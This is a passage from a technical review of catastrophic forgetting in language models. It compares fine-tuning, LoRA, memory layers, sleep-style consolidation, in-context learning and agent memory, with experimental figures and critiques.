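Tang and colleagues first train such a side network for each of nine specialised models, using general questions with known answers. They then train another network to generate side networks for models outside its training set. Its only input is a summary of how a specialised model's activity on 150 general prompts differs from the base model's. They tested this on three new specialities for each of two base models. The repaired models' average score was 93.4% of the base models' on general tests and 99.5% of the fine-tuned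 models' in their specialities.

These figures show that the repair is useful, but they don't show what knowledge remained in the fine-tuned models. The side network learned from labelled answers, so part of the improvement may be new learning. The 93.4% is a share of the base model's score, not of the points lost, so it would be high even without a repair if fine-tuning had done little damage. Tang and colleagues fine-tuned with LoRA, so switching off the added matrices would restore the base model exactly, including everything the specialised model appeared to have forgotten.

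### Training on a model's own outputs

Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce answers from another source, such as a human expert or a stronger model. In on-policy reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Two papers from 2025, *RL's Razor* and *Retaining by Doing*, argue that models forget less with reinforcement learning than with supervised fine-tuning, and link this to training on the model's own outputs. Their explanation is that a task usually has many acceptable solutions, and on-policy training tends to settle on one close to what the model already does. KL divergence is one way to measure this closeness.

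A small example shows the reasoning. Suppose a model answers a question in three ways. It gives a wrong answer with probability 0.6, a correct answer B with probability 0.3, and an equally correct answer C with probability 0.1. Any mixture of B and C solves the task. For a new model q that gives only correct answers, the distance from the original model p is

KL(q‖p) = log(1/P) + KL(q‖p_correct)

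where P is the original chance of a correct answer, here 0.4, and p_correct contains the original probabilities of B and C rescaled to 0.75 and 0.25. The first term is the same for every solution. The second is zero if the new model keeps B and C in their old proportions, which is what it would learn from its own answers after someone had removed the wrong ones. The distance is then log 2.5, or 0.92.

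Now suppose an expert always writes C. A model that copies the expert perfectly moves a distance of log 10, or 2.30, although it solves the task no better. A basic reinforcement learning update favours answers that the model already produces often, so it does not keep the proportions exactly. If each answer's probability can change freely, the model ends between the 0.75 mixture and B alone, at a distance of 0.92 to 1.20, which is still much closer to the original than the model that copies the expert.

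The advantage comes from the data more than from the reward. Supervised fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers would have the same advantage, as would training on demonstrations that resemble what the model would have written. The example also shows that on-policy training can reinforce only what the model sometimes gets right. If the original chance of a correct answer were one in a thousand, the model would need about a thousand attempts for each success, and at zero it would learn nothing. Training on expert answers does not have this limit, so on-policy training may gain some of its stability by giving up plasticity.

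A model's answers to a new task can also change little while its answers elsewhere change a lot. The two-weight model, for example, behaves identically on the new task at (½, −½) and (1, −1) but differently on everything else. The distance on the new task can therefore predict forgetting only to the extent that behaviour on the new task and behaviour elsewhere tend to change together, and experiments have to establish how far they do.

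Harmon and colleagues surveyed finished models and found little sign that reinforcement learning reduces forgetting. Their results for supervised and reinforcement learning on reasoning were so similar that they combined the two. QwQ-32B, which relies on reinforcement learning, lost 5.4 points and gained 10.3. R1 Distill Qwen, which started from the same base model but was trained on another model's answers, lost 6.0 and gained 10.0. Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct lost 21.4 points despite reinforcement learning, partly because it followed instructions poorly and sometimes produced random text in several languages.

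These comparisons are inconclusive because the models differ in their data, length of training and other training stages. A fair test also has to compare models that learned the same amount. Reinforcement learning caused almost no forgetting in INTELLECT-2, for example, but it also produced negligible gains, even on the mathematics benchmarks for which its developers had trained the model.

### Continual pretraining

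When a developer trains a model on another very large corpus, the update is no longer small compared with pretraining. The results still vary widely. In Harmon and colleagues' tests, Qwen models lost between 6.4 and 8.0 points after continual pretraining on code, and one of them lost 12.9 after continual pretraining on mathematics. They also review an earlier study in which most models kept improving and only Llama 2 models got worse, and another in which continual pretraining weakened both the abilities and the safety training of chat models.

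Pretraining usually ends at a low learning rate, and a model that continues at that rate learns a new corpus very slowly. Developers can raise the rate again, which researchers call re-warming, and then lower it a second time. This speeds up learning but changes the weights more, at a point when the earlier lowering may have made the model more fragile. *Forgetting in Language Models* reports the same trade-off between slow training and forgetting in small models, where replay removed most of it. Those models were being fine-tuned, however, and training on hundreds of billions of tokens could use up spare capacity that a short run leaves free.

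Replay also makes the new training longer. If a fraction r of the training data is old, a new corpus of N tokens requires N/(1 − r) tokens in total. *Forgetting in Language Models* normally used one replayed example for every four new ones, or r = 0.2, to limit the extra computing. At that rate, 200 billion new tokens would require 250 billion tokens of training. Retraining from scratch on the new tokens and an original corpus of a trillion would take 1.2 trillion, almost five times as many. One-fifth is not a general rule, because the right share of old data depends on how much the new text differs from the old and how much spare capacity the model has.

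Even if a model forgets nothing, the order of its data may leave it worse than a model trained on everything together. In *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, Harwani and Zheng (2026) examine how early data can impair later learning, an effect they call primacy bias. They trained small image classifiers on pictures with random labels, then mainly on correctly labelled ones. Narrow networks ended up less accurate on the correct labels than networks that had seen those labels from the start, but the gap almost vanished in wide networks. By the end, networks of all sizes did poorly on the random labels, so the narrow ones had lost most of what they had learned early and still learned the later task less well. The narrow networks also reused more of the units that had been most active on the early data, which supports Harwani and Zheng's view that wide networks can learn the new task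 with other units.

The researchers then pretrained language models with 100 million, 500 million and 1 billion parameters. Each model trained on English, code, mathematics, German or Finnish for the first half of its training, and mostly on English for the second half. At all three sizes, the models that started with other material finished with a higher loss on English than those that started with English. Larger models were not clearly less affected, possibly because the researchers also gave them more data, so that models of every size remained short of capacity.

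This experiment does not separate the effect of the data's order from the effect of its amount. A model that begins with English gets nearly twice as much English as one that begins with Finnish, and would probably predict English better even if the Finnish did no harm. Harwani and Zheng reply in part that each half was largely long enough for training to converge. Training a model on the same English and Finnish text mixed together would be a stronger control.

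Their remedy, exposure therapy, reverses replay by mixing some of the later data into early training. In the main test, each ordinary batch had a 30% chance of being replaced by English text from a fixed tenth of the English corpus. The billion-parameter models then finished with a lower loss on English and a lower average loss across English and whatever they had been trained on first. The extra English may account for some of this improvement, since it raises the share of English in the first half of training from zero to 30%. Exposure therapy also requires a developer to know in advance what the model will be trained on later, so it cannot prepare a model for text that nobody has written yet.

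## Do architectural changes solve the problem in large language models?

Parameter isolation protected old knowledge in small image networks, but most of those designs needed task labels, stored examples or a network that kept growing. Researchers have since tried related ideas in language models, using adapters, expert layers, memory layers and parts that learn at different speeds. Such a design solves the problem only if it passes five tests:

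1. It forgets less than ordinary training that has taught the model just as much.
2. It works without a label for each task.
3. It still works after a long sequence of updates.
4. Its storage and running costs stay affordable as it learns more.
5. It beats well-tuned full fine-tuning with replay.

Retention scores mean little unless the models being compared have learned the new material equally well, since a model that learns nothing also forgets nothing. Labels that identify which stage of training covered a request are rarely available in practice. A person who wants a French summary of a medical paper, for example, does not provide one. Adding weights also enlarges the model, which doubles in size after 100 updates if each adds 1% of the original weights. Replay is a demanding comparison because it requires fairly little compute.

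### Low-rank adapters

LoRA, the fine-tuning method in Su and Zhang's experiments, freezes a weight matrix W and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

If W has m rows and n columns, B is m × r and A is r × n, where r is the rank. The scaling constant is α. B starts at zero, so the model is unchanged when training begins. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 16, A and B together have 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 weights, or 0.8% as many. With a rank of 256, they have 2.1 million, or 12.5%.

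LoRA freezes the original weights W but adds BA to them for old and new inputs alike, so training can still change old answers. The low rank of BA restricts the kinds of change that training can make to a large matrix, but in the two-weight model even a rank-1 adapter could produce the harmful change from (1, 0) to (½, −½).

In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on Llama 2 7B. They trained the model on code or mathematics, using either up to 20 billion tokens of raw text or a much smaller set of questions and answers. They measured new learning with Python and school mathematics problems, and retention with the average score on three tests of common sense and school science.

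After 20 billion tokens of Python, the LoRA model with rank 256 solved 22.4% of the programming problems and scored 61.7% on the retention tests. The fully fine-tuned model solved 26.3% but scored only 54.5% on retention. The trade-off curves show that full fine-tuning forgot more at any level of programming skill that both methods reached, so LoRA did not forget less only because it learned less. LoRA improved the trade-off, but it needed far more training to reach a similar level of skill. Full fine-tuning had solved 21.8% of the problems after only 4 billion tokens.

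In mathematics, by contrast, full fine-tuning on raw text reached 29.3% on the school problems and LoRA 20.3%, while their retention scores were almost equal, at 61.3% and 61.6%. Most of this text was English prose, so even full fine-tuning caused little forgetting. When the training data were questions and answers, full fine-tuning again had a slightly better trade-off curve for mathematics, while rank-256 LoRA had the better one for code. Raising LoRA's rank generally made the models learn more and forget more, so the rank works much like λ in a penalty. Whether LoRA also improves the curve depends on the data.

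Later experiments found a smaller gap in learning between LoRA and full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reports that LoRA learned as well as full fine-tuning from small and medium-sized instruction and reasoning datasets, provided the adapters covered all the layers. The best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times higher than for full fine-tuning. LoRA still fell behind when the dataset exceeded the adapters' capacity.

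In reinforcement learning, even a rank of 1 was enough. One run used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each. If each attempt provides one bit of information, right or wrong, the model has to absorb 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for an 8-billion-parameter model has about 3 million parameters. In *LoFT*, Tastan and colleagues narrowed the gap further by making low-rank training imitate the optimiser steps of full fine-tuning. Neither finding shows whether an adapter that learns as much as full fine-tuning also forgets as much.

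In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) compared the two methods by fine-tuning RoBERTa, a small language model, on six classification tasks. The methods reached equivalent accuracy, but LoRA forgot less on all six tasks. However, some combinations of learning rate and α, LoRA's scaling factor, made LoRA forget more than full fine-tuning at nearly the same accuracy.

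Like Abro and Tahir, they used singular value decomposition to split matrices into patterns. They traced much of LoRA's forgetting to "intruder dimensions", which are patterns in the fine-tuned matrix that resemble none in the original. LoRA produced many intruder dimensions among the ten strongest patterns of its matrices, while full fine-tuning produced almost none. When they weakened these dimensions after training, the models became much better at predicting pretraining text and lost little accuracy on the new task. Abro and Tahir's method removes weak patterns instead, but the two findings do not directly conflict because that method decomposes only the change in the weights.

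When Shuttleworth and colleagues fine-tuned a model on several tasks in turn, intruder dimensions accumulated and LoRA tended to forget earlier tasks more than full fine-tuning did, so an advantage after one round of training may not last. Penalties can help within a single round. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) found that plain LoRA lost a substantial amount of old knowledge, and that a penalty similar to elastic weight consolidation reduced the loss by about 4 percentage points. Stronger penalties preserved more old knowledge but made the model learn less, or more slowly.

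A developer can avoid this forgetting by training a separate adapter for each task and leaving the original weights unchanged. Storage is a minor obstacle. Thinking Machines counts 0.7 billion parameters in a rank-256 adapter covering every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, so a rank-16 adapter has about 44 million, and about 180 of them take up as much space as the model. But the system has to choose the right adapter for each request, which is the routing problem again, and a request that needs two skills may not suit any single adapter.

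### Adding a language to selected layers

Adapters may do less damage if they cover only the layers that the new material needs. Earlier studies suggested that multilingual models handle the input language in their first layers, work in something close to English in the middle, and convert the result back in their last layers. Owodunni and Kumar (2025) applied this idea in LayRA, the method in *Continually Adding New Languages to Multilingual Language Models*. They put rank-8 adapters in the first ten layers and the last two, trained the embedding table and the head, and froze the rest of the model.

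"Continually Adding New Languages to Multilingual Language Models" added Galician, Swahili or Urdu to Llama 3.1 8B, using about 1.2 billion tokens for each language, and also tested its best methods on Qwen 2.5 7B. Full continual pretraining caused the most forgetting. LoRA in every layer caused less, and LayRA, which applies LoRA only to selected layers, generally caused the least, especially in English. LayRA's average score was more than a point higher than every other method's in 12 of 19 groups of experiments. But full training and ordinary LoRA learned the new languages more efficiently, so part of LayRA's advantage in retention may come from learning less.

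Owodunni and Kumar tried two ways to add a second language. In the first, they continued training the adapted model and then applied only half of the resulting weight change. They suggest that later languages may need an even smaller fraction. In the second, they trained a separate model for each language and averaged the weights, so each language kept half of its own change. With ten languages averaged equally, each would keep only a tenth. Both methods seem likely to leave less room for learning with every added language, but the experiments stopped at two.

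Owodunni and Kumar did not compare LayRA with replay because they assumed that the original training data was unavailable. But if the model wrote well in all its languages, it could have generated text to replay in place of that data.

Other developers have already adopted the choice of layers. *Enemray* (2026), a model for Hassaniya, a variety of Arabic spoken mainly in Mauritania, confined its continual pretraining to the first ten and last two of its 42 layers. The supervised training that followed added adapters to every layer, so the middle layers stayed unchanged only during the first stage.

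### Expert and memory layers

LoRA's added matrices take part in every calculation, whereas an expert layer uses only some of its weights for each token. The layer divides a large block of weights into smaller blocks called experts. A small trained function called a router scores the experts for each token, and only those with the highest scores run. The others do not affect the output, so their gradients are zero and training on that token does not change them. If old and new texts use different experts, they cannot interfere through the experts' weights, but they still can through the router and the attention layers, which all texts share.

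A layer with 10 to 100 experts can separate knowledge only coarsely. A memory layer replaces the experts with a million or more small slots, each with a key and a value, which are both lists of numbers. The layer turns a token's features x into a query q(x), finds the k keys that match it best, and adds up their values:

y = Σᵢ sᵢVᵢ

Here Vᵢ is the value in slot i, and sᵢ is a weight that depends on how well the slot's key matches the query. The gradient for Vᵢ is the gradient for y multiplied by sᵢ, so it is zero for every slot outside the best k.

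Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, put a memory of one million slots in the middle of a model with 1.3 billion parameters. Training every slot that the new data used still caused catastrophic forgetting. Some slots serve general purposes, such as grammar, and nearly all text relies on them. The researchers therefore chose which slots to train with a formula that search engines use to find the distinctive words in a document:

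score = (share of this batch's lookups) × log[(N + 1)/(n + 1)]

N is the number of batches in a sample of general text, here 1,000, and n is the number of those batches that used the slot. A slot that accounts for 1% of the lookups but appears in all 1,000 batches scores zero, because log(1,001/1,001) is zero. A slot that accounts for 0.1% of the lookups but appears in nine batches scores 0.001 × log(1,001/10), or about 0.0046, so training changes this slot and not the first. For each batch of new facts, Lin and colleagues trained the 500 slots with the highest scores (0.05% of the memory) and froze the rest of the model.

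Researchers taught the model 1,000 facts from a trivia quiz, one at a time, then tested it on Natural Questions, a separate set of factual questions. They scored its answers by F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer. F1 fell by 89% after full fine-tuning, 71% after LoRA and 11% after sparse memory fine-tuning, although the model learned the new facts about equally well with each method. The 89% drop was only about 0.12 in absolute terms, because the ordinary model had started with an F1 of about 0.14, judging by runs whose learning rate was too low to have any effect.

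The researchers also drew trade-off curves by varying the learning rate, the rank and the number of slots, and sparse memory fine-tuning did best there too. In a second experiment, the model learned from 1,824 Wikipedia passages. With the memory layer, it again learned the new material as well as it did with the other methods, and forgot much less. The design therefore improved the trade-off between learning and forgetting on these tasks.

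In another comparison of LoRA and full fine-tuning from the same study, two runs with plain gradient descent learned the trivia about equally well, with an F1 of 0.58 for LoRA and 0.56 for full fine-tuning. LoRA kept more on Natural Questions, at 0.09 against 0.05, but its loss on mathematics problems rose from about 1.5 to 2.2, while that of full fine-tuning rose from about 1.5 to 2.0. Which method forgets less can therefore depend on which old ability a researcher tests.

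Memory layers need no task labels. The model learned its lookup during pretraining, when it saw many kinds of text together, which avoids the difficulty of training a router on one task at a time. Lin and colleagues also kept the lookup fixed by training only the values and freezing all the layers before the memory. Given an old question, the model therefore still retrieves the same slots with the same weights, although the content of those slots may have changed.

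If the router changes, intact knowledge can become unreachable. Suppose a router scores two experts at 2.0 and 1.9 for an old question and uses only the higher-scoring one. If later training raises the second score by 0.2, the question goes to the second expert, although neither expert has changed. When Lin and colleagues fine-tuned the whole memory model, including the lookup, it forgot far more. That run also changed all the other weights, so it does not show how much of the forgetting came from the lookup.

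Long sequences of updates could also be a problem because the memory could run out of separate slots for new facts. A question and all the paraphrases of its fact typically had 100 to 500 slots in common, but training as few as 25 was enough to teach some facts. A million slots would hold 40,000 facts if each needed 25 slots of its own, or 10,000 if each needed 100. Facts can share slots, so this is not a strict limit, but then they could interfere with each other. An experiment with 1,000 facts is too short to show when interference would begin.

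Lin and colleagues did not compare their method with replay, which they consider inefficient because the stored data has to grow with the model's experience. Their method also depends on old data, though it needs only a count for each slot instead of the text. Forgetting increased when they took the background counts from the trivia questions instead of general text.

*Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) extends the approach by adding memory layers to existing models. It again reports fast learning with little forgetting, while full fine-tuning learned little and badly damaged mathematical reasoning. It also tests a new way to choose slots, based on KL divergence. This improved retention when the new data gave only a weak training signal, but the balance between stability and plasticity varied from task to task.

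### Parts that update at different speeds

An ordinary language model uses the text in its prompt immediately but retains none of it after the session ends, while its weights store what it learned in pretraining and then stay fixed. In *Introducing Nested Learning*, Behrouz and Mirrokni (2025) propose a range of update speeds between these extremes. Their framework, Nested Learning, treats a model as a set of nested learning problems, each updated at its own rate. They say it can "mitigate or even completely avoid" catastrophic forgetting. The accompanying paper, *Nested Learning* (2025), compares Hope, a model built on this principle, with transformers and recurrent networks.

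Hope passes each token's features through a chain of blocks:

y = M_k(… M₂(M₁(x)))

Each block accumulates gradients and changes its weights only after its own set number of steps. With intervals of 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 steps, the fastest block changes ten times as often as the slowest. The fast blocks can respond to recent material while the slow ones keep older knowledge. The design resembles McClelland and colleagues' theory, in which the hippocampus learns quickly and the neocortex slowly, but it has several speeds instead of two.

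The two-weight model shows the effect of updating weights at different speeds. Suppose w2 changes at every step with a learning rate of 0.1, while w1 changes every 100 steps with a rate of 0.01. By the time w1 first changes, w2 has fallen almost to −1, which solves the new task. The accumulated gradients then lower w1 to 0.9, w2 adjusts, and the old answer settles at 0.91 instead of ½.

Changing both weights at every step with the same two learning rates also gives 0.91, so the protection in this example comes from the lower rate, not the delay. If w1 is the fast weight and w2 the slow one, the old answer falls to 0.09, much worse than with ordinary training. Different speeds therefore help only if the old knowledge is in the slow weights. One important difference in a large model is that its slow blocks combine gradients from much more varied material.

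In *Language Models Need Sleep*, Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026) make more cautious claims about Hope than those in the original announcement. They write that Hope's direct transfer of knowledge from fast to slow blocks can postpone forgetting but still uses the same fixed capacity. Forgetting can also occur when all the blocks update at the same time. They designed the sleep framework to move knowledge into slower weights before the faster ones lose it.

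### Consolidation during sleep

The framework alternates between a waking phase, in which the model processes new input, and a sleeping phase, in which it trains on text it has generated.

1. It computes the fast block's new weights but does not apply them yet.
2. It adds a small expert to the next slower block. This expert is a pair of thin matrices, like those in LoRA.
3. It treats the current model as a teacher. The student is a copy with the fast block's new weights, the new expert and none of the temporary experts that the fast block had gained in earlier sleeps.
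4. It trains only the new expert until the student behaves like the teacher.
5. It applies the new weights, clears the fast block's temporary experts and keeps the new one in the slower block.

Step 4 trains the student in two ways. The student writes text and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each token, which is a form of on-policy training. It also continues passages that the teacher began, and receives a reward if its continuation is close to the teacher's in meaning and wording.

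A second stage, called dreaming, is meant to improve the model's grasp of the new material. Given some text, the model writes synthetic training examples. The router adds a randomly chosen expert while the model writes, so that the examples combine ideas that don't normally occur together. The procedure keeps the examples that produce the largest gradients and a few random ones. It then fine-tunes a copy of the model on each example and rewards the model for writing those that improve the copy's performance. This stage builds on SEAL, a method from MIT. MIT EECS's *Teaching large language models how to absorb new knowledge* explains that a model using SEAL generates its own training data and works out how best to learn from it.

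*The sleep framework*, a Google Research post of 27 October 2026, presents the method as a way for models to keep learning new facts after deployment. The table shows the percentage of questions that models answered correctly about passages they had studied, without seeing the passages again.

| Method | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.9 | 31.9 |
| Fine-tuning on the passages | 33.4 | 32.0 |
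| SEAL | 46.7 | 43.2 |
| Sleep without dreaming | 35.7 | 36.2 |
| Sleep with an ordinary transformer | 48.1 | 44.3 |
| Sleep with four memory speeds | 48.9 | 46.2 |

Most of the improvement came from the synthetic examples. With one passage, the full method gained 17.0 points over the original model, and removing dreaming eliminated 13.2 of those points. Using four memory speeds instead of an ordinary transformer added only 0.8 points with one passage and 1.9 with 200. The experiment measured how well the models learned new facts, so it provides little evidence about what they forgot.

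In more direct tests of forgetting, Behrouz and colleagues gave models with 3 and 8 billion parameters three class-incremental tasks, with 70 to 150 classes of text. Hope with sleep consolidation had the highest accuracy, ahead of elastic weight consolidation, Hope without sleep consolidation, a method with an external learner, and learning from the prompt alone. The comparison did not include full fine-tuning with replay.

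In another test, models learned to translate Manchu and Kalamang, two languages absent from their pretraining. Models that learned from the prompt alone did much worse when they learned the languages one after the other than when they learned each separately. Hope with three stages of consolidation did almost as well in sequence as separately, and versions with fewer stages did less well. Models with ordinary fine-tuning forgot at least one of the languages badly. IT之家's *告别知识截止日* (2026), a Chinese news report on the Google post, describes Hope's result as near-zero loss over several stages of learning, but two languages are a very short sequence.

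The framework also did well on texts of up to 10 million tokens in BABILong, a test in which a model has to find and combine facts scattered through a long text. Two other small models performed similarly up to about 1 million tokens and then declined sharply. All the small models, including Hope, had been fine-tuned for the test and did much worse without fine-tuning. The large models had not been fine-tuned for it, so their early failure is weak evidence that the new design is better.

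On a set of visual puzzles, Sleep succeeded in 80% of attempts and SEAL in 72.5%, but this result is weaker than it looks. There were only eight test puzzles with five attempts each, so the difference is 32 successes against 29.

The stability-plasticity trade-off remains inside the slowest block. In tests on long documents, performance fell when Behrouz and colleagues made that block change more often, which they attribute to weaker retention. Faster blocks can clear their temporary experts after passing on what they hold, but the slowest block has no slower block to pass its contents to, so it could keep growing. Each new expert of rank 64 would add 524,288 parameters to a layer 4,096 features wide, and a thousand would add about 524 million.

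The researchers suggest reserving the extra parameters in advance and switching them on gradually. This fixes the model's final size but limits how much the model can add, much as the supply of unused units limits adaptive resonance theory networks. Their experiments added five small blocks and kept the number of active parameters the same, so they do not show what happens once the reserve runs out.

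For the same number of training steps, ordinary fine-tuning was four times as efficient as the sleep method. But it took 3.6 to 4.8 times as long to reach the same scores on three mathematics competitions.

Repeated training on a model's own output also carries risks. Behrouz and colleagues cite an analysis by Jeonghye Kim and others in which a related kind of self-training reduced performance on unfamiliar problems by up to 40%. Behrouz's group argues that consolidating knowledge in new parameters before dreaming lowers this risk, but tests on a couple of languages or a single set of 200 passages are too short to settle this. *Do Language Models Need Sleep?* (Lee, McLeish and colleagues, 2026) studies a different sleep-like method, so it is not a replication of Google's results.

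### Separation, capacity or rehearsal?

The argument for separate weights is that they prevent interference, whereas penalties and replay limit the damage it does in shared weights.

The best evidence for this argument comes from a comparison Lin and colleagues made within their memory layer. They trained the same number of slots in two versions. The first chose the slots that the new facts used most, and the second also discounted slots that general text used. With enough slots, both versions learned about equally well, but the second forgot less. Capacity and architecture were also the same, so the difference came from which slots they trained.

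Some of the other gains may come from changing the model less. In *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting In LoRA via Mean-Field Attention Dynamics*, Koubbi, Hernandez and Boussard (2024) analysed a simplified model of attention and found signs that forgetting sets in once the adapter's change to the weights passes a threshold. Forgetting also depended on the model's depth. If this holds in real models, a low rank or a small multiplier protects old knowledge partly by keeping the change below the threshold. A lower learning rate or a shorter training run might do the same without a new architecture.

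Extra capacity is another possible explanation. Lin and colleagues replaced a block of about 50 million weights with a memory whose values contain about a billion numbers, so their model was much larger than the models they compared it with, even though it used few memory slots for any one token. Capacity alone did not prevent forgetting, which was severe when the same memory model was fully fine-tuned. It may still have helped, and a comparison with an ordinary model of equal total size would show how much.

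Behrouz and colleagues measured the effect of added capacity more directly, but on a mathematics test rather than a test of forgetting. Their 8-billion-parameter model scored 73.8% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, before the extra training and 79.2% after it. Without the added parameters, it reached 78.2%, so they accounted for 1 point of the 5.4-point gain and the training procedure accounted for the rest. The competition has 30 questions, so 1 point is an average of 0.3 more correct answers per attempt, over 16 attempts.

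The sleep framework also depends on rehearsal. During consolidation, the student learns to reproduce the teacher's behaviour on text that the models generate, much as in Robins's method. *Forgetting in Language Models* achieved good retention in an ordinary model, with no new parts, by using a KL penalty on self-generated text. This is the most important baseline for the sleep framework, and the comparison should hold the amount of generated text, the computing budget and the new learning equal. It should also continue for dozens of updates, because LoRA's advantage tended to disappear over a sequence of tasks.

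Even where separation works, old and new knowledge lose the benefits of sharing weights. A quiz answer may need little sharing, but a better way to find errors in a program should improve many related skills, so a few rarely used slots may be the wrong place to store it. Lin and colleagues tested only factual learning, and they point out that a system can already handle new facts by looking them up in documents. They consider coding and reasoning harder cases because it is less clear what a system would look up.

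## Learning without changing the weights

A deployed language model normally has fixed weights, so no conversation can overwrite what it learned in training. It can still use newer information, because its predictions depend on the text in its context window, which is the text it can take into account at once. Researchers call this in-context learning. Suppose a team moves its weekly meeting from Tuesday to Thursday. There are three ways to give a model this information.

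A user can tell a model that a meeting is on Thursday by typing it into the conversation. The model computes a key and a value for each token and keeps them in a cache. When the user later asks about the meeting, the model matches the question against these keys, much as a memory layer finds its slots, and the values for "Thursday" influence the answer. The model loses access to the fact when the session ends.

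The team can also put the announcement in a document store. Software splits the documents into passages and indexes each one by its words or by an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When someone asks about the meeting, the software finds the few passages closest to the question and adds them to the prompt. The fact remains available between sessions, but it reaches the model only if the search finds it.

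The third route is to use an agent, a system in which a model carries out long tasks with tools. The agent can write a note such as "meeting now on Thursday, according to Ana" and retrieve it in later sessions like any other document. Often a language model decides whether the new note should replace an older one that lists the meeting for Tuesday. Agents can also save skills, such as a procedure for booking a room.

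All three routes give the model new information through its context window. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes external memory as turning recall into recognition and retrieval. How much a new fact helps the model therefore depends on how well it learns from text in its context.

### Context compared with weights

In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same invented facts either by fine-tuning it on them or by putting them in its prompt. For the largest datasets, the prompt included only an eighth of the documents.

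One dataset had 3,600 examples about fictional celebrities. For some of them, the name always came before the description, as in "Daphne Barrington" followed by the title of a film she had directed. The test reversed the order, giving the description and four possible names. The model was right almost every time with the whole dataset in context, but after fine-tuning its accuracy was close to zero, well below the 25% expected from guessing. The fine-tuned model always preferred names that had come after a description in training, so the score reflects a learned bias as well as a failure to reverse the facts.

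Context had a smaller advantage over fine-tuning in a more realistic test. The test used 2,200 short articles about 110 categories of animals and objects, and the researchers replaced their names with nonsense words. Here fine-tuning did produce some correct reversals, perhaps because related facts supported them. Neither method did well on categories that had only one fact in the articles.

Combining fine-tuning with learning from context often gave the best results. Lampinen and colleagues had a model draw inferences from the facts in context, then added those inferences to the fine-tuning data. This usually matched or beat learning from context alone. The main experiments used one model, and for a smaller version of it, learning from context did worse than fine-tuning on some tests. On an invented mathematical procedure, learning from context worked better with few examples, but only fine-tuning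 kept improving as the number of examples grew.

*When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) puts the two methods on a common scale. The gain from having data D in context when predicting a text Q is

Γ = ℓ(D) + ℓ(Q) − ℓ(D followed by Q)

where ℓ is the negative log-probability the model gives to a text. If the context raises the probability of the right answer from 1/16 to 1/2, the gain is 3 bits. If fine-tuning on the same data raises it only to 1/8, the gain is 1 bit.

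A model may fail to learn from a context even when it is complete and well organised. For *CL-bench*, Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had experts write 500 contexts containing new knowledge, such as the legal system of a fictional country, along with 1,899 tasks that depend on it. In February 2026, ten leading models solved 17.2% of the tasks on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. Without the contexts, a model solved less than 1%. Newer models probably score higher. The contexts averaged only about 10,000 tokens, so length alone can't explain the failures.

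### What happens as the context grows

Chroma's 2025 report *Context Rot* found that 18 models became less reliable as their input grew, even on simple tasks. Models have since improved quickly at finding information in long contexts. In OpenAI's eight-needle test, a model must return the reply to one of eight similar requests hidden in a long conversation. At 512,000 to 1 million tokens, GPT-5.4 scored 36.6% and GPT-5.5 scored 74.0%, according to OpenAI figures reprinted by CodingFleet. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 96.3%, the programmer Simon Willison reported on his blog.

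Models still do worse on harder tasks as the context gets longer. On a test of following links through a large network, Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 91.1 with 256,000 tokens and 79.4 with a million, according to Agentpedia, which took the figures from the company's own report on the model. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (2026) found that four flagship models gave up on long searches, or offered uncertain wrong answers, well before their context windows were full.

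Length may matter less than what fills it. The share of attention that a model gives to the relevant passage is

a* = e^(s*) / (e^(s*) + Σⱼ e^(sⱼ))

where s* is the passage's match with the question and the sⱼ are the matches of everything else. A thousand irrelevant tokens that each score 10 points lower leave the passage with 96% of the attention. A single rival with the same score takes half.

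*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) tested this on small open models by hiding a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in other text. With neutral filler, a model with 1.5 billion parameters answered at least 96% of questions correctly at lengths up to 32,000 tokens. When similar sentences about codes replaced the filler, accuracy fell to 11–21% at 8,000 tokens or more. Most of the loss came from sentences that gave the river a different code.

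However, nothing in this test indicates which of the two codes given for the river is correct, so even a perfect reader would be right only half the time. The contradiction is in the data, and a date or a source could resolve it, as the second input did in the two-weight model.

Shortening the context can also do harm. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) gave agents tasks of 2 to 32 dependent steps. Its fitted slopes imply that each doubling of the number of steps cut the odds of success by about 36%, or by about 50% when the researchers compressed the context. Padding the context left the rate of decline about the same, so the number of steps seems to have mattered more than the number of tokens.

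### The dilemma in external memory

In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed 435 works on agents that keep information between sessions. They conclude that the stability-plasticity trade-off returns in the agents' external memory. In their account, plasticity comes from writing and updating memory entries, and stability comes from checking, auditing and forgetting them. Forgetting helps stability here because outdated entries compete with good ones.

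In the meeting example, the agent should replace Tuesday with Thursday if the meeting has moved permanently, but not if a colleague is guessing or the change applies to one week only. If the agent keeps both notes, it still has to choose between them when someone asks about the meeting. The correct note can also be in the store but fail to reach the model, as happens when the software retrieves three notes and four others match the question better. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) calls this functional forgetting.

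In *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms*, Ding and Wu (2026) measured the stability and plasticity of six memory systems. They wrote 56 short histories. In some, the system should accept a valid update, and in others it should keep what it had despite weak or unreliable evidence against it. In the table, plasticity is the percentage of questions about the first kind of history that the system answered correctly, and stability is the same percentage for the second kind.

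| Memory system | Plasticity | Stability | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 28.6 | 54.5 | 41.5 |
| MemoryOS | 54.5 | 66.1 | 60.3 |
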